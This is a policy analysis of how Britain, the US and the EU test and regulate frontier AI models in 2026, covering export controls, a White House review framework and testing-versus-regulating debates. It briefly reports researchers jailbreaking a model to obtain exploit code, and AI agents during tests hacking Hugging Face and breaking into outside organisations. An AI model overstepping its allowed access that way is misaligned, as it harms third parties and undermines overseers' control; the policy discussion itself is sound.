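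It would also have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling in Britain. Parliament could try to reach further by placing duties on any developer with British offices or staff. But if American law barred a company from sharing a model with foreigners, the company would have to break one country's law to obey the other's. Most would probably obey American law, because their headquarters and most of their computers are in the United States. A request without legal force, like the one in September, would not create this conflict, and a British legal duty might have given the companies a respectable reason to refuse it.

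Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, went further. He called any British AI strategy that relied on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal weakens his prediction but does not disprove it. The reversal showed that Britain can still persuade the White House, but also that its access depends on doing so.

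Parliament could set a legal minimum and leave deeper cooperation to voluntary agreements. The law might require developers to give the institute brief access to any frontier model they intend to sell in Britain, and to tell it when they are withholding one. The second duty would be a very small burden on companies, and Parliament would not have to rely on press reports to learn of gaps in testing. The institute would still depend on its existing agreements for classifier scores and weekly meetings.

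Since the interruption came from the American government, Britain also needs a better agreement with it. The two countries' 2024 agreement on joint testing did not prevent the September request. A more useful one would set a maximum time for the American review and guarantee the British institute some days of access before release. It would still depend on which administration is in office, which is why Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access.

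## From findings to action: advice, early review and delayed releases

A test result can lead to anything from analysis, such as a report on trends, to direct intervention, such as delaying a release, blocking a product or fining its developer. The table lists six responses from mildest to strongest, with examples from Britain and the United States.

| Step | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
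| Publish a trend | Frontier AI Trends Report, December 2025 | Ranking of 35 models, July 2026 |
| Tell the developer privately | More than a dozen reports to OpenAI, 2025 | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 |
| Brief ministers or other agencies | NCSC issues a warning after the Zero Energy test, 2026 | CAISI tests GPT-5.6 during talks between officials and OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Name a model in public | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
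| Ask for a delay | No publicly known case | White House request about GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
| Block or fine | No legal power | Commerce Department block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |

White House offices made the request about GPT-5.6, and export officials at the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models. The American testing centre, then called CAISI, did neither itself. In the EU, the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

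A stronger government action does not always have a larger effect. One private report from government testers led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards. By contrast, when CAISI publicly named GLM-5.2, people had already been downloading the model's weights for three weeks, and nobody could recall the copies.

### How a British finding travels

AISI has no legal powers, so others have to act on its findings. It usually tells the developer first. If testers have found a way past a safeguard, they can share the prompts that worked so the company's engineers can reproduce and fix the problem. Anthropic fixed problems in an early classifier this way, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent after CAISI's tests. Such fixes take some engineering time but rarely threaten a launch date, so companies have little reason to resist them.

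Developers find it harder to respond to a finding that a model is very good at something dangerous, because customers often pay for the same ability. AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, supported OpenAI's view that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold in the company's safety policy. A government finding that supports such a view can have some force, because crossing a threshold commits the company to stronger protections. But the company can rewrite its own policy, and in this case it released the model within days.

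The finding also went to the NCSC, which told all organisations that such models change their risks. The British government advised the possible victims of an attack but took no action on the model itself. Such advice needs no new law, and it can help a hospital decide to update its software sooner. It would work less well for biological risks, since people cannot protect themselves from a new pathogen by installing an update.

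Ministers could also ask a company to delay a release, but they could not enforce the request, and the company would find it much harder to accept than a bug report. No British minister is publicly known to have made such a request because of an AISI test, though a private one might never come to light.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets out

The American government has a more formal process, at least on paper. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days from 2 June 2026 to design it. They were the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the cybersecurity agency, CISA. The process has five parts:

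1. **Benchmark.** The departments develop a classified way to measure a model's advanced cyber abilities.
2. **Threshold.** The NSA's director determines the level of ability that makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. **Engagement.** A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
4. **Access.** The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
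5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government work together to choose who gets the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. A developer that follows every step could therefore wait much longer than 30 days after handing over a finished model before selling it widely.

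The departments need only consult NIST, which houses CAISI, on the design. On the threshold, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials as appropriate. The order does not name NIST among them and never mentions CAISI. It thus gave the leading role to the intelligence and security agencies, although CAISI already had experience of testing frontier models.

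The section ends with a clause stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause gives developers limited protection. It covers only section 3, and a later section preserves the powers that other laws give to departments, including export controls. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company could not sue on the basis of the clause alone.

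The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, described the order, which came with no new funding, as "stopping short of formal licensing". It warned of gaps if large developers refused to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

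### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government intervened in two releases that June, before the departments had finished the framework.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

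According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. An official told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

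The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws. It also gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If that comparison is right, the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for someone with the Amazon report to check.

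Neither side could appeal to an agreed measure of severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone can discover or obtain it

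By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these. A shared scale could help officials decide when to act. But the companies drafting this one would also be subject to it, so officials might reasonably want a body such as CAISI to do the scoring.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

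Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a notice in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export the models. This included "deemed exports", in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. The government had therefore required an export licence for 18 days, which in practice took the models away from Americans too.

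Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It offered to have its staff work alongside the evaluators and to provide computing power for the government's own tests.

### The restriction on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the restrictions on it became public. On 24 June Lutnick told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, according to a source who spoke to Axios. The source said the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to limit the release because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

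On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. The company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve individual customers. It objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users and cyber defenders, but complied because it considered this the best route to a wider release within weeks.

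CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. In an interview that day, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not describe any of them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Without details, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay removed a serious danger or hardly improved the model.

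In both cases CAISI tested the model after officials had restricted it, and its work seems to have helped the developer get the restrictions lifted. This is an unusual role for a safety body, because people tend to expect such a body to warn of dangers. It also puts the testers under some pressure, because a company losing customers every day and officials who want the dispute to end will both prefer a quick, favourable answer.

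### An unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. The executive order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and many people outside the industry had expected to read it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", the official said, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

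Officials showed the text to companies the next day. They had earlier shared a draft and received comments, but nobody at this meeting could scan or photograph the document. As a result, some of the companies expected to follow it were working from memory a month later, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

What the public knows comes from people at these meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

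- A covered model has closed weights, state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are released.

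The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies, "you know what I mean". This may cause few problems for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose best models would meet almost any definition. A smaller company with a model just below the frontier is more likely to have trouble, and less likely to have been at the meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers feared the system would entrench closed models that could be marketed as government-approved.

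Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, confirmed the exemption with three people familiar with the policy. The exemption makes some sense, since open models trail closed ones and the government mainly wants to prepare for new abilities. But by summer 2026 the best open models were only four to seven months behind in hacking. A closed model that would have needed a month's review in January could have an open equivalent by August, with no review and with safeguards that anyone can remove. The review can therefore give defenders time, but it cannot keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long.

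Officials also asked companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. This lets testers examine roughly what the public will get and avoids the problem of a developer changing the model after the test. But a flaw found a month before launch is expensive to fix, and by then the company will have planned its marketing and promised the model to customers.

The framework also left open which trusted partners would get models early and whether they could include foreign governments. That became a practical question for Britain in September, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

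### The September pledge

On 29 September the heads of six companies signed a separate safety pledge at the White House. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. The website of China's national radio, in 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), listed four layers of control:

1. internal controls and monitoring, to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
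2. an internal team that runs these controls and corrects problems
3. independent outside reviewers who assess whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the company's board that makes sure the company fixes what they find

The companies also promised to watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to meet regularly to work on standards. President Trump called the pledge morally binding, but it includes no penalty for companies that break it. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) described it as non-binding.

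None of the four layers involves a government test. The pledge asks companies to find and fix their own problems with help from outside reviewers, so it is closer to reporting findings privately to the developer than to asking for a delay. It could still be useful. After a summer in which models from several companies reached real systems during tests, a board committee with a duty to follow up might have insisted on changes sooner. The pledge's usefulness depends largely on who chooses the outside reviewers and whether they can publish what they find.

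Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to give the pledge legal force. Voluntary practices commonly become binding rules, but this change would seem inconsistent with the administration's opposition to licensing.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that it already is. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, called the arrangements a "de facto AI model licensing system". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, sets out the reasoning, which comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

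1. The government decides what standards a new frontier model must meet.
2. It decides who gets the model early.
3. It decides when the company may release the model to the public.
4. Companies believe that it will punish them if they refuse.
5. So the government runs a licensing system in all but name, without clear authority from Congress.

The claim about standards has the weakest support. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products through negotiation with officials, but nobody has shown that the officials applied a fixed standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which also describes the arrangement as a licensing system, says that "nobody knows what the requirements are", including the administration. A system with unknown requirements can still work like licensing if officials can refuse permission, but it is a bad system because companies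 cannot prepare for it and officials can treat similar models differently.

The evidence that officials decide who gets a model early is much better. According to Axios, they approved GPT-5.6's first customers, and Anthropic wrote that it restored Mythos 5 to certain American organisations after the government approved. The September request about AISI extended this control to a foreign government. The executive order describes choosing partners as a collaboration, but OpenAI had little room to disagree in June.

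The White House denies that it controls when models are released. When news outlets reported that it had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", an official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the official also pointed out that the June order bars mandatory licensing. The claim that no permission was required is probably legally correct for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had received a request and not an order. It would not have been correct for Fable 5 in June, when the Commerce Department required a licence. Later releases offer some support for the White House's position. Anthropic and OpenAI released five notable models in September alone, so the review was evidently not creating a long queue, although it may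 have delayed some of them.

The argument depends most on whether the government punishes companies that refuse its requests, because a request that a company can safely refuse is not a licence requirement. The order of events looks bad for the administration. Officials asked Anthropic to pause its release, the company went ahead, and the government forced the models off the market within three days of the launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a restriction it openly disliked.

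Other explanations fit these events too. The Amazon report gave the government a security reason to act against Fable 5, even if it misjudged the danger. OpenAI began working with officials on its release before Anthropic lost access. Anthropic had been in a legal and political fight with the Defense Department since February, so a company on better terms with the administration might have less to fear. Just Security adds that industries often accept voluntary rules for selfish reasons, and OpenAI may have wanted the government's goodwill whether or not it felt threatened.

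These points make deliberate punishment harder to prove, but they weaken Conner's conclusion less. OpenAI only needed to see that the government could take a model off the market in a day despite the no-licence clause, whatever the reason for acting against Anthropic.

The legal basis for using export controls this way again is uncertain. Congress passed the export control laws, but according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply. The government withdrew the controls after 18 days, which removed the most obvious opportunity for a court to decide the question.

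*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, by Reddy, goes too far in saying that the government used the order's voluntary system to shape the terms of two releases within weeks. The framework did not exist until August. In June the government used export law against one company and made an informal request to the other. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to those two companies in June, but the August framework does not necessarily work the same way. It also exempts open models, whereas a normal licensing system covers everyone who sells the product.

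If it is licensing, it lacks the usual protections. A company refused a licence can normally ask for reasons and go to court, but a company that agrees to a request has nothing to appeal. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review when that happens. Anthropic, which lost far more than OpenAI in June, has also asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

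The best evidence against Conner's view would be a developer that openly declined the 30-day review, released a covered model and suffered no consequences. Even then, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the model was covered, because the threshold is classified.

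## Should the body that tests also regulate?

Controlling a dangerous AI model involves finding out what it can do, setting the level of danger at which a government should act, and imposing consequences when a model or company crosses that level. The dispute is over whether one body should do all three. This question is separate from whether to have binding rules, because people who want strict rules may still want testers who don't enforce them.

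In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) finds facts, and no public body does the other two tasks for frontier models. The US government spreads the tasks across several agencies. The EU gives all three to the European Commission, whose AI Office can test a model and then start a case against its developer.

### The EU AI Office

The Office's powers become stronger step by step, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*:

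1. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and similar material.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if those documents are not enough, or if its Scientific Panel of outside experts warns of a serious risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint panel members to do the testing.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
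4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands access or orders changes. If the developer offers to fix a problem during these talks, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

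The Act requires the developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not say exactly how dangerous a model may be. Companies help to set that threshold, even though the same body tests and regulates. Under the code of practice that most of these developers have signed, they write their own criteria for an acceptable risk, and the Office judges whether the criteria are good enough.

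Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package, did not change these powers or dates, but it expanded the Office's role. The Office now also supervises AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Chatbots such as ChatGPT fall into the first group.

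So far the Office has mainly asked for information. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests, with extra questions for the developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

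The hardest case so far concerns that summer's accidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI, whose agent had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter asking the European Council to ensure full enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

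Four months is too short a time to call this a failure. The Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in August 2023 and opened a formal case against X within months, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission also prefers informal talks with developers. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these "a first tool of choice" and commits the Commission to using formal powers only where talks are not enough.

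The Office's size is a more lasting problem. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

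### The case for one body

The argument for having one body both test and regulate is that its findings would have an effect, its testers would be sure of access to AI systems, and its experts would work where officials make decisions.

The premise about effect is legally correct. A developer can release a model despite a worrying report from AISI, whereas the Commission can order changes. In practice the difference has been smaller. American testers found flaws that OpenAI fixed within one business day without being ordered to, while the Commission had not publicly ordered a change to any model by late November. An order matters most when a company disagrees with the testers or would lose a lot of money by following their advice. The Commission has not yet publicly decided such a case, so the premise remains largely untested.

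Legal powers help with access. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents left gaps, the Office could demand more, while AISI could only have asked again. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this might mean it does not cover the summer's accidents. The Commission apparently reads its powers more broadly, since it lists AI acting outside human control among the risks that the rules address. If the lawyers are correct, the EU has a strong right to examine models on sale but a weak one before release, when AISI does its most useful work.

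Expertise is easier to use when the people who ran a test can explain it to the people who decide. A tester may write that a model "did not complete" an attack, and a lawyer in another department may read this as proof that it cannot. Having one body test and regulate makes such misunderstandings less likely but doesn't rule them out. Even in the EU's combined body, safety specialists and compliance staff work in separate teams, so results still have to pass between them. Britain could send some of AISI's technical staff to advise a separate regulator.

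### The case for separate bodies

Supporters of separate bodies argue that companies tell more to testers who cannot punish them. The incentive can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose that admitting a flaw costs a company an amount *D*, mostly in delays and penalties. Hiding the flaw costs *C* if testers discover it, which they do with probability *q*. A company that cares only about money will admit the flaw if

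*D* < *qC*.

If admitting a flaw costs a company €20 million and being caught hiding it costs €300 million, the company will speak up only if it thinks the testers have more than about a 7% chance of finding the flaw themselves. Admitting a flaw to testers without legal powers costs little more than the repair. A regulator can instead make concealment more expensive or be more lenient with companies that confess, as European competition officials are when they spare the first member of a cartel to come forward. The Commission does something similar in AI by promising to place more trust in developers that sign its code of practice and to ask more questions of those that don't, such as Meta.

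The threat of a fine therefore discourages openness most when testers are unlikely to find problems on their own. This is a concern for an Office with 38 safety specialists. A regulator also can't easily compel the practical help that companies now give AISI.

The other main argument for separating testing from regulation is that researchers should be free to report doubt. AISI published a long list of reasons why its Zero Energy range was easier to attack than a well-run real network. If AISI had been preparing to fine OpenAI, AISI's lawyers might have wanted a shorter list, since OpenAI could have quoted every item in court. Conversely, officials who want to avoid a court case may play down a worrying result.

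Regulators do handle uncertain evidence, though, and courts don't expect science to be certain. A body that both tests and regulates can protect its researchers by letting them publish their results before anyone decides whether to open a case. A separate body risks having its reports read less carefully, because ministers can ignore them. Concern about uncertain evidence is therefore at least as good a reason for a publication rule as for a separate body.

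Regulatory powers can also turn a technical finding into a trade dispute. Soares reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. A body that only publishes tests gives foreign governments less to complain about, but they may still oppose its work. The White House asked companies to withhold models from AISI, even though AISI cannot fine anyone.

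### Aircraft, cars and medicines

Older industries divide the tasks in several ways. The table sets three of them beside the AI systems.

| System | Who finds the facts | Who sets the limit | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office, outside experts and developers | Developers propose, the Office judges | Commission |
| UK frontier AI testing | AISI | Nobody | Ministers, by request only |
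| US review of cyber abilities | NSA | NSA's director | White House and Commerce Department |
| US air accidents | National Transportation Safety Board | Federal Aviation Administration | Federal Aviation Administration |
| US car safety | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and manufacturers | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration |
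| EU medicines | Companies run trials, the European Medicines Agency assesses them | EU law and the agency's guidelines | Commission |

A government body can have the power to obtain evidence without the power to punish, although people debating AI often treat the two as inseparable. American air accident investigators can compel witnesses and companies to provide evidence, but they cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. They recommend changes, and the aviation regulator decides whether to make them. Congress gave the investigators full independence in the 1970s, partly because an investigation may find that the regulator was at fault. American law also keeps the investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

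Evidence from aviation also suggests that people admit mistakes more readily to a body that can't punish them. In 1976 the regulator had NASA collect pilots' confidential reports, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to officials who could take away their licences. This would be harder to copy in AI. A report from one of thousands of pilots can stay anonymous, but so few companies build frontier models that anyone in the field could guess which one a report described. Investigators also mostly work after a crash, whereas AI testers want to act before a release, so the comparison fits accidents such as those of summer 2026 much better than routine testing.

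Car safety supports the case for having one body both test and regulate. The US car-safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out. It can also order recalls. Nobody seems to think that setting the standards makes its crash tests dishonest, partly because other people can buy the same car and crash it too.

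However, the agency can buy its test cars from a dealer without the manufacturers' cooperation. Crash test results are also more repeatable than a model's scores, which depend on how hard testers work to draw out its abilities. Once a model's weights have been copied, nobody can recall them the way a manufacturer recalls a car for repair. Car buyers also want a safe car, whereas many customers of an AI company want the same hacking ability that worries the testers, so a bad result may attract some of them.

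Critics of voluntary testing like the comparison with medicines because a medicines agency can keep a drug off the market. But these agencies seldom test drugs themselves. Companies run the trials, and the agency checks the evidence. In the EU, scientists at the European Medicines Agency then recommend a decision. Their opinion carries great weight, but the Commission formally makes the decision.

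Drug regulators had decades to develop this system, and a drug does not change after approval unless the company applies again. A drug also stays off the market while the agency reviews it, which can take a year or more. AI developers may release several models in a month, and those models normally go on sale if officials do nothing. Governments could copy the division between scientific advice and final decision much more easily than they could copy the timetable.

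The comparisons support giving testers a legal right to evidence and leaving penalties to another body, at least until the tests are more reliable. A body that does both can work, as the American car safety agency has for more than half a century, but that agency relies on measurements that others can repeat.

### The NSA's threshold

In the US, Executive Order 14409 has the director of the NSA both set the classified threshold for cyber abilities and decide which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no technical expert outside the process can catch a mistake. If the NSA chooses a poor test, it will judge models by that test and have little reason to notice the problem.

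The organisation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE. They already have secure buildings and staff experienced in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The assessors would examine the evidence, but federal officials with security clearance would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for government use.

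The order contains no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive a model before the public does. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish these criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA, so that a power company or hospital group could see why it had or had not qualified.

Outside assessors would probably catch some technical errors. But they would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department funds several of these centres and the NSA is part of that department. A laboratory that hopes to renew its contract may be slow to tell its sponsor that a threshold is wrong. The assessors would also need time, but the developer may offer the government no more than 30 days with a covered model before giving it to partners.

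Secrecy causes much of this problem. The car-safety agency also both sets limits and applies them, but outsiders can read its standards and repeat its tests. The NSA has good reason to hide some of its test material, since a published list of attacks would help attackers. It could still publish a general description of its method and the number of models it has judged, which would give outsiders a little to check without requiring a new assessor.

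### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress that would create binding federal oversight of frontier models. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place, but they differ in who does the testing.

| Proposal | Who tests | Main control | Likely place of CAISSI |
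|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards | No role in the July text |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before every release of an advanced model | Uncertain, but probably not the main tester |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release | Gains powers over developers |

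An earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have established the existing centre in law within the Commerce Department (Office of Rep. Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). The July version instead gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would make the rules, receive incident reports, and license the independent organisations that check developers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

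*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill's July text never mentions CAISI. The commerce secretary would appoint the new under secretary without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. CAISI could continue to test models and write voluntary guidance, but companies would have a more important official to satisfy, and the centre's best staff might well move to that official's office. Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version of the bill in November that adds a category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

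Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system in which independent organisations do the testing. Unless the new regulator absorbed CAISSI, CAISSI's natural role would be to check those organisations' methods or handle tests that need classified knowledge. The system would separate testing from punishment more clearly than the SAFE AI Act would, but its quality would depend on private testers, who might be paid by the companies they examine.

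The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to combining testing and regulation in one body. It would let the centre require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of AI research. The centre, a small office that now works by agreement, would gain some of the strongest powers over AI in any democracy. Its staff would need to learn how to defend decisions in court, and companies might become more guarded with them. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months.

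Congress could also strengthen the centre without making it a regulator. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would protect the centre from sudden closure and leave decisions about release to others.

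Separating testing from regulation can fail if the testing body lacks capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework that required testing by the centre before release. The centre could not have blocked a model, and a developer could have released one if the tests missed a deadline. If the centre had two teams and each needed 15 days per model, they could finish four evaluations in a 30-day month. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five notable models in September 2026, so the fifth would have been released before its test was finished.

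The bills' chances improved in November, when Democrats won both houses. They hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. If President Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, so many Republicans would have to join them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far, and the other two bills have none.

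The administration is meanwhile relying on private auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that its new Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. This may create the kind of independent testers that the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would need, but so far there is no regulator to license them.

### Britain waits for principles

In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but the government would rather agree on international principles first. If it does so, AISI will remain a testing and research body with the same voluntary access, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change that.

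The government has a reasonable argument for waiting. The leading developers are mostly American, so British rules would work better if other countries had similar ones. But international principles usually take a long time to negotiate and may be vague when they arrive. They would also not settle who does what in Britain, because a country can sign up to human control of AI whether or not its testers have legal powers.

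A bill could turn AISI into a regulator, which would put its relations with developers at risk. Parliament could instead leave AISI as it is and give enforcement to a new body, which would compete with it for the same few specialists. Or it could treat AISI like the air accident investigators, giving it a legal right to models and documents while another regulator decided on penalties. This last design seems the best fit for Britain, because it addresses AISI's main weakness, the lack of such a right, and lets its researchers go on publishing their doubts. Parliament would still have to require the regulator to respond publicly to AISI's recommendations, or a company could hand over its model and ignore the findings.

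### One test result in three systems

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Three weeks before a company plans to release a new closed model, testers recruit 60 people without laboratory training. They ask each person to complete a harmless procedure that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Thirty can use the model with its safeguards on, and 30 have only a search engine. Twelve in the first group succeed, and four in the second.

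The model appears to raise the success rate by 27 percentage points. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 48 points. The model very probably helps, but the testers can't tell whether it helps a little or a lot.

In Britain, AISI would send the developer the result and the prompts that got past the safeguards, and would brief ministers. It could report the whole range from 5 to 48 points, since no penalty would depend on it. The developer would probably strengthen its filters, and AISI might have time to test them again. If the developer thought the risk acceptable and kept to its release date, ministers could ask for a delay or publish a warning, but they could take no further action against the model.

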